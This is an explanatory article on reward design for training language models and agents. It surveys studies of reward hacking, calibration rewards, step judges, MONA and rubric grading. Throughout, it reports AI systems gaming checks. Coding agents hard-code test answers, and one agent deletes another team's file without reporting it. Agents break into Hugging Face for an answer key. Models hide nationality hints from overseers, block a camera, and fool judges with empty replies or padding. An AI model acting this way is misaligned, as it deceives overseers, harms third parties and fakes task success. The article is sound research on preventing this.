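An agent that can read the tests can write the expected answers straight into its program, which is called *hard-coding*. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three coding agents 154 hard contest problems. They put each problem in a folder with its test file but kept some of the tests hidden.

They treated nine of the problems separately because the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the instructions. In one problem, for example, any pair of numbers that meets certain conditions is a valid answer. For one input, every pair of the form (*A*, 1) is correct, but the test accepts only (20250126, 1).

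| | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded answers, 145 clear problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Hard-coded answers, 9 ambiguous problems | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% |
| Rule of thumb instead of a solution, 145 clear problems | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |

The 44.4% figure represents only four of the nine ambiguous problems, but the contrast with the clear problems is still large. This is because nobody could guess the number 20250126, so a program passes only if it hard-codes the answer. A faulty check can thus make cheating the only behaviour that earns the reward. Gabor and colleagues acknowledge that what an agent should do with such a problem is debatable.

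The rules of thumb are harder to classify. In one example, Claude Code's program searched every possibility when *n* was 3 or less and printed 0 for anything larger, with a comment that most of the large tests probably had the answer 0. In three cases, a program of this kind passed the hidden tests too. Hidden tests work well against memorised answers, but they don't help when they share the pattern that the agent exploited in the visible tests.

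These agents were already trained, so the experiment doesn't show what training on such tests would teach them. It also dates from 2025, but newer models cheat in similar conditions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which covers six frontier models, reports that 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any other agent's work. They had read that work is accepted if it passes the visible tests.

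### Learning to say "silver"

A strict check may also make an agent more likely to learn a hack from some other part of the reward. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), an AI company describes training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write short texts under a list of rules. A text on the benefits of exercise, for example, had to be all in lowercase, contain no commas, use the word "energy" twice and have exactly five sentences. The reward was

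$$(1 - w)\,V + w\,H$$

where *V* is the score for following the rules, *H* is 1 if the text contains the word "silver" and 0 if it doesn't, and *w* is the weight of this hidden bonus. The prompt never mentioned silver. The experiment kept the bonus the same and changed how the program computed *V*:

| How the program computed *V* | *V* during training | Steps until half the texts contained "silver" |
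|---|---|---|
| 1 only if the text met all nine rules | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counted | 1 from the start | 47 |
| 1 if the text met any one rule | 1 from the start | 51 |
| Average over nine rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

According to the company, training responds to any differences in reward between texts. When no text meets all nine rules, or every text does, *V* is the same for all of them, and their rewards differ only by the bonus for the word "silver". When *V* is an average, it varies with how well each text follows the rules, and those differences compete with the bonus.

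Suppose *w* is 0.1, text A meets eight of the nine rules, and text B meets only six but contains "silver". With averaging, A earns 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8 and B earns 0.9 × 6/9 + 0.1 = 0.7, so training favours A. If a text has to meet all nine rules to earn the 0.9, A earns 0 and B still earns 0.1, so training favours B.

This account also fits what happened when the company added a rule against words containing the letter "v". The rule should have discouraged the hack, since "silver" breaks it, but it made the hack worse, apparently because so many ordinary words contain a "v" that the rules became harder to satisfy.

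However, the study used a tiny model and a planted bonus, and it reports only one number for each setting, without showing how much repeated runs would vary. The two averaged scores differ by 19 steps, almost as much as the 20 steps between the strictest score and the nine-rule average. Averaging also only delayed the hack, since half the texts eventually contained "silver" under every setting in the table. On coding tasks, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* found that hacking began slightly later with credit for each test passed than with credit only for passing them all, but the difference was not statistically significant.

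The strictest setting also gave partial credit, since a failed text scored higher if it contained "silver". With a true all-or-nothing reward, the model would have learned nothing from its failures, including the hack. The experiment is therefore most relevant to designers who combine a pass-or-fail check with a small bonus, such as one for correct formatting. When the model can't yet do a task, the bonus is the only reward it can earn. Making the bonus smaller doesn't help under GRPO, which divides by the spread of the rewards.

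Training can also reinforce a hack that rarely occurs by chance. In a separate test with stories about an ancient forest, 0.16% of the model's stories contained the word "Tuesday" before training. After 100 steps of training with a bonus for the word, 47.7% did. An agent has to stumble on a hack before training can reinforce it, just as it has to stumble on a solution. If the hack is easier to find, training is likely to start reinforcing it earlier.

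### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Even a check that never makes a mistake can teach a model something its designer doesn't want. Suppose a question-answering model earns 1 for the correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If its best guess is right with probability *p*, guessing earns *p* on average. The model therefore earns more on average by guessing than by admitting it doesn't know whenever *p* is above zero, even when it guesses a stranger's birthday at random and *p* is about 1/365.

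Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that grading answers only as right or wrong is one reason models state falsehoods with confidence. They asked an open-weight model three times for Kalai's birthday, with instructions to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Tuning a model to do well on such benchmarks rewards it for guessing.

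They propose to penalise wrong answers. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*t*/(1−*t*) for a wrong answer. Answering then beats "I don't know" if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

Multiplying by 1−*t* gives *p*(1−*t*) > (1−*p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 90% a penalty of 9. (For 75%, the paper lists a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

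This grading is equivalent to giving a model partial credit, such as 0.5 or 0.9 of the full reward, for admitting ignorance. Adding *t*/(1−*t*) to all three scores and then multiplying them by 1−*t* gives 1 for a correct answer, *t* for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. Neither step changes the advantages under GRPO or which behaviour earns the most reward.

Like other partial credit, credit for saying "I don't know" can keep a model from improving. A model that solves 4% of its problems earns 0.04 on average by trying and 0.5 by saying "I don't know" every time. If training pushes it to give up on everything, it will never get enough practice to do better, like the robot arm that held on to its brick. Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing wrong answers mainly in evaluations, where this problem doesn't arise.

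A wild guess does almost no harm and might be useful when anyone can check the answer in a second. Guessing becomes reward hacking when a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, as it would from a medical assistant, but both earn the same reward.

### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, keep the model answering but have it also state how confident it is. Let *c* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *q* be the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The reward is

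$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The first term is the ordinary right-or-wrong reward. The second is a penalty equal to the squared error of the stated confidence, called the *Brier score*. A right answer with 60% confidence earns 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.6² = −0.36. A wrong answer with 100% confidence earns −1.

If the answer is right with probability *p*, the average reward is

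$$p\left[1 - (1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)\,q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The subtracted square is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. It then earns *p*² on average, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. For example, a model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if it states 60%, but only 0.2 if it states 100%.

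Both terms are necessary. With the penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score of 0 by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0, while an honest attempt with a 50% chance of success would score −0.25. With the first term included, the deliberately wrong answer still earns 0, but the honest attempt earns 0.25 on average.

The choice of penalty matters too. A common alternative adds ln *q* for a right answer and ln(1−*q*) for a wrong one. For any given answer, the model still does best by reporting its true confidence, but the penalty has no upper limit. A model that has a 50% chance of being right and says so would average 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19. It would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which scores 0. Damani and colleagues show that their guarantee extends to other bounded penalties that make honesty the best policy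 for a given answer.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. In two thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs the model needed, so some uncertainty was appropriate. They measured the *calibration error*, which is the typical gap between the model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right. If a model's stated confidence is 90% and it is right 60% of the time, its calibration error is 0.3.

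| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other tasks | Calibration error, six other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With the confidence penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained with the penalty was almost as accurate as the one trained without it, and far better calibrated. In a separate training run on mathematics problems, the penalty lowered the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy was 72.7% with the penalty and 72.9% without it.

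In the middle row of the table, the model's error rate exactly equals its calibration error: 37% on the training task and 46% on the others. A model that claimed to be certain of every answer would produce the same match. The model's stated confidence was also no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

The comparison is a little unfair to the right-or-wrong reward, because the model trained with it had never practised stating a confidence. Part of the improvement is also possible without changing the reward. A second model, trained afterwards to predict whether the first one was right, reached a calibration error of 0.07 on the training task and 0.24 on the others, though this requires running two large models. Damani and colleagues' model still had a large error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks, and they note that it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers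 that contradict one another.

The penalty gives a model something to learn even when all its attempts fail, because the penalty for a wrong answer is smaller when the model's confidence is low. But this only teaches the model to lower its confidence when it is failing, without showing it how to succeed.

### When the check is a proof

A test suite tries a program on some of its possible inputs. A formal proof covers every case, and a proof checker such as Lean verifies every step. This makes formal proof the task where an all-or-nothing check comes closest to the goal. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows, however strange the argument looks. (A fault in the checker could break this guarantee, and Lean did have one such bug, but faults in test suites are far more common.)

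The remaining gap is between the theorem the mathematician had in mind and the statement in the file. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, illustrates it with Fermat's Last Theorem. A two-line definition states that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3,

$$a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

This statement is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It still looks right, and Lean accepts it as well-formed.

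That mistake is harmless in a reward, because nobody can prove a false statement and the agent would earn nothing. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are dangerous. If the designer had written "there exist" instead of "for all", the agent could prove the statement at once with the numbers 1, 1, 1 and 3, since 1 + 1 is not 1. Lean would correctly accept this proof, and the agent would earn the same reward as for one of the most famous proofs in mathematics.

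An expert can spot such slips in a two-line statement. Some statements are much longer, because Lean's standard library doesn't yet contain the definitions they need. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of additional code. The company Axiom had its system prove the classification of finite simple groups, and about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what that theorem means. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of these definitions carefully. Without such a check, the best evidence that the statement is right is that the system proved it. This is reasonable evidence against a slip that would make the theorem false, such as leaving a group off the list, but not against one that would make it easier to prove.

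A valid proof can also prove less than the headline result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of its theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. The headline result of one paper is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only one of the paper's corollaries. Xena stresses that OpenAI never claimed otherwise, so this isn't cheating. But a reader who saw only that the code had passed the checker might credit it with more than it proves, and a training program that rewarded any accepted proof would reward these proofs as if they established the headline results.

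With formal proof, the designer no longer has to anticipate every way an argument could go wrong, but still has to make sure that the statement being proved is the intended one. This approach doesn't work for most goals, because nobody can write a condition like "a reasonable client would accept this logo" as a formal statement.

### Cheating beyond the training task

Learning to cheat on a check may change how a model behaves elsewhere. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic for the finding that models that hack their rewards can become *emergently misaligned*, meaning that after being trained into one narrow kind of bad behaviour, they start to show other kinds. According to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Anthropic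 found in August 2026 that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

Both findings concern what happens after a model learns to cheat, which it can do under either kind of reward. They are a strong reason to fix faulty checks, but not a reason to prefer all-or-nothing rewards to graded ones.

Cheating can also spread without further training. In Vaid's experiments, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", and most copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". When the agents moved to a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen none. Even if a dishonest solution is rejected and earns no reward, other agents can still learn the trick from the record.

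Agents sometimes take shortcuts that go well outside the task. In July 2026, agents running on an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find the answer key to a cybersecurity test. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* notes that reward hacking is one suggested explanation for the break-in.

Current models differ enormously in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. In early December 2026, the rates included:

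| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

An agent can also cheat while meeting the condition being checked. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. Because the deletion did free up space, the agent would have received full marks on a pass-or-fail check of free space.

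The rates show that a capable agent doesn't have to cheat often. We can't tell from them how much of the difference between these models comes from the form of the reward, because the models also differ in size, training data and safeguards.

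## What happens when a model awards the partial credit?

A program can count how many tests a piece of code passes, but it can't check whether one line of an argument follows from the line before, or whether a medical answer leaves out an important warning. To give partial credit for these, developers use a *judge*, a language model that scores another model's work. Some judges score each step of the reasoning, and others score the whole answer against a list of criteria. Judges make partial credit possible on almost any task, but a model trained on their scores can learn to write answers that score well without being any better.

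### Marking every step

Researchers call a reward for the final result an *outcome reward* and a reward for an intermediate step a *process reward*. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They counted wrong final answers and had people check the solutions with correct final answers for mistakes in the reasoning.

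One problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model's solution correctly worked out 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12, and an outcome reward gives it full marks even though it says that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day".

Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model in several ways. One version learned from its own solutions that reached the right answer, and another learned to imitate solutions written by people. Each version then wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a judge model picked one. The outcome judge learned to predict whether the final answer would be right, while the step judge learned from human marks on the steps of 1,560 solutions.

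| What the model learned from | How one solution was picked | Wrong answers | Flawed reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Its own right answers | Outcome judge | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome judge | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Step judge | 14.1% | 3.5% |
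| Human solutions, then outcome judge's scores | Outcome judge | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then step judge's scores | Step judge | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Supervising the reasoning had little effect on how many answers were right, but a large effect on how often the reasoning behind them was sound. The figures for flawed reasoning are rough because the people marking the steps often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would fall to 7.9% if both markers had to find a mistake, and rise to 31.7% if one was enough.

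Surprisingly, the outcome judge did about as well as the step judge. Its predictions agreed with the human marks on steps 85% of the time, but with only 77% of the final-answer labels it had trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it is easier for a judge to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where faulty steps rarely lead to the right answer.

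About six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) found a clearer advantage for step judges on harder problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, they collected about 800,000 human marks on the steps of 75,000 solutions and used them to train a judge based on GPT-4. The judge estimated the chance that each step was correct and multiplied these estimates to score the solution. When it chose among many solutions to each of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, the solution it scored highest was correct for 78.2% of them. On 234 questions from recent exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, the step judge chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome judge and 61.3% for a majority vote.

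The two judges had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison using smaller models trained on the same solutions. The step judge did better again. They think marks on the steps make credit assignment easier, because they show where a mistake is, while a wrong final answer shows only that one exists.

They also call their result a "negative alignment tax". An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up in exchange for safety, but in this case the method they consider safer also performed better. However, they used the judge only to choose among finished solutions, never to train the model that wrote them. A model in training keeps changing in response to the scores, and can end up producing outputs unlike any the judge was trained to score.

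### Why DeepSeek avoided step judges

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, point out that DeepSeek listed step judges among its unsuccessful attempts when developing R1. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct. Models didn't mark steps reliably enough, and people couldn't mark enough of them. DeepSeek also expected a learned judge to lead to reward hacking, and retraining the judge would have complicated the process. It did consider step judges useful for ranking finished answers, which is how Lightman and colleagues had used theirs.

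Developers have tried to avoid paying people to mark each step by having a model continue from it many times. If eight of ten continuations reach the right answer, the step gets 0.8. In their survey, Yang and colleagues cite a study that found that these marks were often worse than human ones. One likely reason is that a strong model can recover from a bad step, and a weak one can fail after a good step.

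### Adding up the scores

Cheng and colleagues trace much of the reward hacking to how training combines the scores. Reinforcement learning normally credits each action with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. Suppose a judge scores steps from −1 to 1, and a model restates a problem, writes down the right equation and then solves it incorrectly:

| Step | Judge's score | Credit by sum | Credit by minimum |
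|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the problem | 0.9 | 1.2 | −0.5 |
| Write the equation | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Solve it incorrectly | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

When the step scores are summed, the whole solution earns 1.2. Restating the problem twice more raises the total to 3.0, while a correct solution with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 earns only 2.4. The model can also raise its total from 1.2 to 1.7 by leaving out the last step, which means it never solves the equation.

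With the minimum, the wrong solution earns −0.5 and the correct one earns 0.7. Padding doesn't help, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. In the method of Cheng and colleagues, every step up to the worst one gets the worst score as its credit, and any later steps get 0. To avoid rewriting the training program, they approximate this by multiplying each score by a weight:

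$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

The program then adds up the weighted scores as usual. At their setting of *T* = 0.1, the mistake in the example gets more than 99.99% of the weight, so the total is almost exactly −0.5.

In one training run, a model wrote a wrong solution with three planning steps followed by six calculation steps. The scores added up to 2.54 from the first step onwards, but to −0.17 from the fourth step onwards. Because each step was trained on the sum of the scores from that step onwards, training encouraged the planning and discouraged the calculation, and the model learned to plan without solving anything.

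Training on the sum collapsed at around training step 25. By step 80 the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. The best version trained on the minimum averaged 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from training on a verifier's right-or-wrong rewards. On one of the benchmarks, training with a step judge reached the same accuracy as training with the verifier in about 30% as many training steps.

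The minimum delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. By training step 270, the model had learned to reply with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The judge scores each step without access to later ones, so it finds no mistake in a polite remark even when no solution follows. Cheng and colleagues saw reward hacking in every run that relied on the judge alone.

They avoided it by adding a verifier's reward on 800 of the 8,000 training problems. This also gave the best average result, 53.3%, which was five points above the verifier alone. But 4.5 of those points came from AMC23, a benchmark with only 40 problems. Combining the two rewards also gave the best results on two other models, beating the verifier alone by 3.8 and 2.7 points.

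### How far training can fool a judge

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, used a step judge's scores as the only reward. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on the problems of the 2024 AIME, once with each of two judges:

| Judge | Score for the whole solution | Score during training | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | The last step's score | From about 0.1 to over 0.8 | 3–4% at best |
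| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | The lowest step's score | 1.0 within 100 steps | 0% |

With the Qwen judge, the model ended up giving the same answer to every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no mistake, so even its lowest score is perfect. Using the lowest score as the reward removes the incentive to pad a solution, but it lets a model get a perfect score by saying almost nothing.

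With the Skywork judge, the model wrote elaborate solutions that were wrong. To see how much of the higher score came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained model. The wording accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The rest of the gain may not reflect better mathematics, because the model still got almost every training problem wrong.

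This was a hard test for the judges. The model could solve hardly any of the problems, so it had little chance of raising its score without exploiting the judges. Cheng and colleagues' model could already solve many of its test problems, and it improved for a long time before it began to exploit the judge.

The judges did notice some errors. When Tiwari and colleagues changed the numbers in a question but left the solution as it was, the Qwen judge's score fell by 0.85 on average, and that of a 7-billion-parameter Skywork judge fell by 0.45. But when they removed the question altogether, the scores fell by only 0.07 and 0.20. (A judge can sometimes guess the question from the solution.)

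The researchers also searched for strings of text that would raise a judge's score when added to a flawed solution. A string of 100 tokens raised the small Skywork judge's average score on eight new solutions from 0.305 to 0.924. The successful strings were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "therefore". The same search method raised the larger Skywork judge's score only from 0.320 to 0.377, and didn't raise the Qwen judge's score at all. Yet ordinary training taught a model to get a perfect score from the Qwen judge within 100 steps, so a judge that resists one kind of attack may still be a poor source of rewards.

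### Rewarding the result or approving the means

Step judges are also part of a disagreement about safety. An agent rewarded only for outcomes can achieve them by means its designer would never have allowed. In their 2022 post *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes*, Stuhlmüller and Byun argued for building systems from steps that people can understand and check. Lightman and colleagues similarly argue that process rewards encourage reasoning people endorse, while outcomes are only a proxy for good behaviour.

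Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant trained to maximise its users' total satisfaction. It might influence them to want things that are easier to provide. If people instead rate each action on its own merits, the assistant earns nothing extra for changing what they will want later.

The drawback is that someone has to understand each action. A program can reward a chip design for using little power and space, but approving each design decision takes an expert. Uesato and colleagues therefore recommend outcome rewards when there is a reliable and complete measure of success, and process rewards otherwise.

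The case against process rewards is that they replace the goal with a judge model's scores. If the judge gives a useless step a high score, nothing in the reward corrects it. The models that learned to write "Thank you." or to announce a solution without giving one were trained on scores for their steps, with no check on their final answers.

Some process rewards also don't restrict how the agent pursues its goal. A judge that estimates each step's chance of leading to success, as the Skywork judge does, can give a high score to any step that tends to work, whether or not a person would approve of it.

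Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, designed a training method that keeps outcomes out of the approval. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary agent learns to choose the action at step *t* that maximises the first of these two expressions, while a MONA agent maximises the second:

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_t^I + r_t^A$$

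Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward, and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer in advance. It gains nothing from setting up a trick now that would raise its later rewards. The approval is a kind of reward shaping, but since later rewards don't count, its errors don't cancel as they do with potential-based shaping, and the agent learns whatever the overseer approves of.

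The Google DeepMind researchers tested the method on three tasks where an agent can cheat by combining two or more steps. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A judge checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very simple tests, such as ones that all had the same expected output, and a poor program that passed them. With MONA, easy tests earned no extra reward at the first step. The model got a lower reward in training, but its programs did better on a separate, thorough set of tests.

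In the second task, a model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, and the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model avoided naming the nationality but hinted at it through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio", and an English teacher with identical finances as having "very little disposable income". The MONA model didn't learn this code, and scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

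The third task was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, and the attempt ended when the camera detected this. Agents that took enough future steps into account learned to block the camera and push in both boxes, while the MONA agent pushed in one.

Hacking returned when the approval depended on outcomes. In a version of the loan task, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each summary, then scored the summary by the result. The model learned to hint at nationality in a way the fixed copy responded to. MONA therefore needs an overseer who judges whether a plan looks good without seeing how it turns out.

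MONA's drawback is that an agent can't learn a good strategy the overseer doesn't understand. In its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, AlphaGo played a move that top players at first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would be very unlikely to learn such a move. Their experiments don't show how much useful performance MONA would lose on a real task, because the only reward it lost in them came from cheating.

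MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as hard-coding the expected outputs in the programming task. The researchers consider these hacks easier to detect, and advise designers to make each step as large as an overseer can evaluate accurately. They intended MONA for future systems whose plans people can't follow. They didn't recommend it for the systems of January 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor well enough.

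### Scoring an answer against a rubric

Many answers have no verifier and no clear sequence of steps to mark. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models on such questions by giving each question its own rubric. A language model read a good reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, each of which a judge could check separately. It labelled each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

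$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here *c*_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The weights *w*_j were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

In another version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the weighted sum. Compared with a judge that rated answers without a rubric, it raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. (These are relative gains, not percentage points.)

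The source of the rubric mattered. In a smaller experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 of the HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

| What the judge had when rating answers in training | Test score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
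| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric was useful mainly when it contained expert knowledge. The medical results are somewhat circular, because HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics. In the main comparison, the same model gave the rewards in training and judged the test answers. The science questions are a more independent test, and the gain there was much smaller.

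### Nine criteria out of ten

One question in the medical training set describes a patient with dangerously acidic blood and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The reference answer gives 780 milliequivalents as the full correction but recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is dangerous.

Suppose the rubric has three essential criteria, four important ones, two optional ones and one pitfall. The weights add up to 3 + 2.8 + 0.6 + 0.9 = 7.3. Answer A explains everything well, including the risk of correcting too quickly, but recommends 1,500 units, so it fails one criterion, the essential one on the dose. Answer B gives the right dose but leaves out two important explanations.

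| | Criteria met | Weighted score | Score if the dose is mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A, ten times the right dose | 9 of 10 | 6.3/7.3 = 0.86 | 0 |
| Answer B, right dose | 8 of 10 | 5.9/7.3 = 0.81 | 0.81 |

With the weighted sum, training would favour the dangerous answer, because the sum still gives A credit for the nine criteria it meets even though one failure makes them worthless. The judge made no mistake, since A does meet those nine.

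A rubric score can also rise because the judge credits criteria that the answer doesn't meet. The weak medical grader in the 2026 experiment did this more and more often. Epoch AI's tests are more like the dose problem, because work that met most of the criteria was still unacceptable.

A designer can make the correct dose mandatory by setting the whole score to 0 if the dose is wrong. Xiao and colleagues used a simple rule of this kind for shuffled paragraphs, where an answer earned partial credit only if it used each paragraph exactly once. But if every answer in a group gets the dose wrong, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

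The designer can avoid this by giving the dose more weight than all the other criteria together. If the dose has a weight of 7 and the other criteria total 6.3, an answer with the wrong dose scores at most 6.3/13.3 = 0.47, and one with the right dose scores at least 7/13.3 = 0.53. Any answer with the right dose then beats any answer without it, but training still rewards a careful wrong answer more than a careless one.

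Gunjal and colleagues tried changing the rubrics, though they didn't test either design. The test score was 34.9% with only the essential criteria and 37.2% with the full rubrics, which suggests that the less important criteria are worth keeping. With all the criteria but no importance labels, the score was 38.8%, so modest differences in weight didn't help.

### Ranking answers within the passes and the failures

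Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, apply the same principle to mathematics with a method called HERO. A verifier first sorts a model's answers into passes and failures. A learned judge then ranks the answers within each group. Let *s* be the judge's score, rescaled so that the lowest in the group is 0 and the highest is 1. The reward is

$$-\alpha + 2\alpha s \;\text{ for a failure,}\qquad (1-\beta) + 2\beta s \;\text{ for a pass}$$

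With α and β both at 0.05, failures earn between −0.05 and 0.05, and passes earn between 0.95 and 1.05. Suppose one of four answers passes, but the judge prefers two of the others:

| Answer | Verifier | Judge's score | HERO's reward | Advantage under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | 2 | 0.95 | +1.73 |
| B | Fail | 5 | 0.05 | −0.45 |
| C | Fail | 3 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | Fail | 1 | −0.05 | −0.70 |

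A is the only answer that passes, so it gets the lowest reward for passing. Training on the judge's scores alone would encourage B most. HERO encourages only A, and discourages B slightly less than the other failures. HERO's average reward is always within 0.05 of the share of answers that pass, so, unlike an ordinary pass-rate reward, it can't rise while that share falls by more than ten percentage points.

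This protection is weaker when every answer fails. If A had also failed, the rewards would range only from −0.05 to 0.05, but ordinary GRPO divides by their standard deviation, so B would get an advantage of about +1.52, nearly as much as a lone correct answer. The judge's scores allow the model to learn from problems where the verifier provides no signal, but the direction of training then depends entirely on those scores. If a model learned to exploit the judge, it would probably start on these problems.

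Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on three sets of 2,000 problems, and compared HERO with using the verifier or the judge alone. The table shows average accuracy on four test sets with answers that a program can easily check, followed by accuracy on two test sets where GPT-4o had to compare the model's answer with the correct one:

| Training problems | Judge alone | Verifier alone | HERO |
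|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 56.4% / 54.6% | 58.3% / 57.1% | 62.0% / 66.3% |
| Hard to check | 55.1% / 53.7% | 47.4% / 54.2% | 56.8% / 56.5% |
| Half of each | 55.1% / 54.0% | 56.1% / 58.9% | 58.8% / 64.1% |

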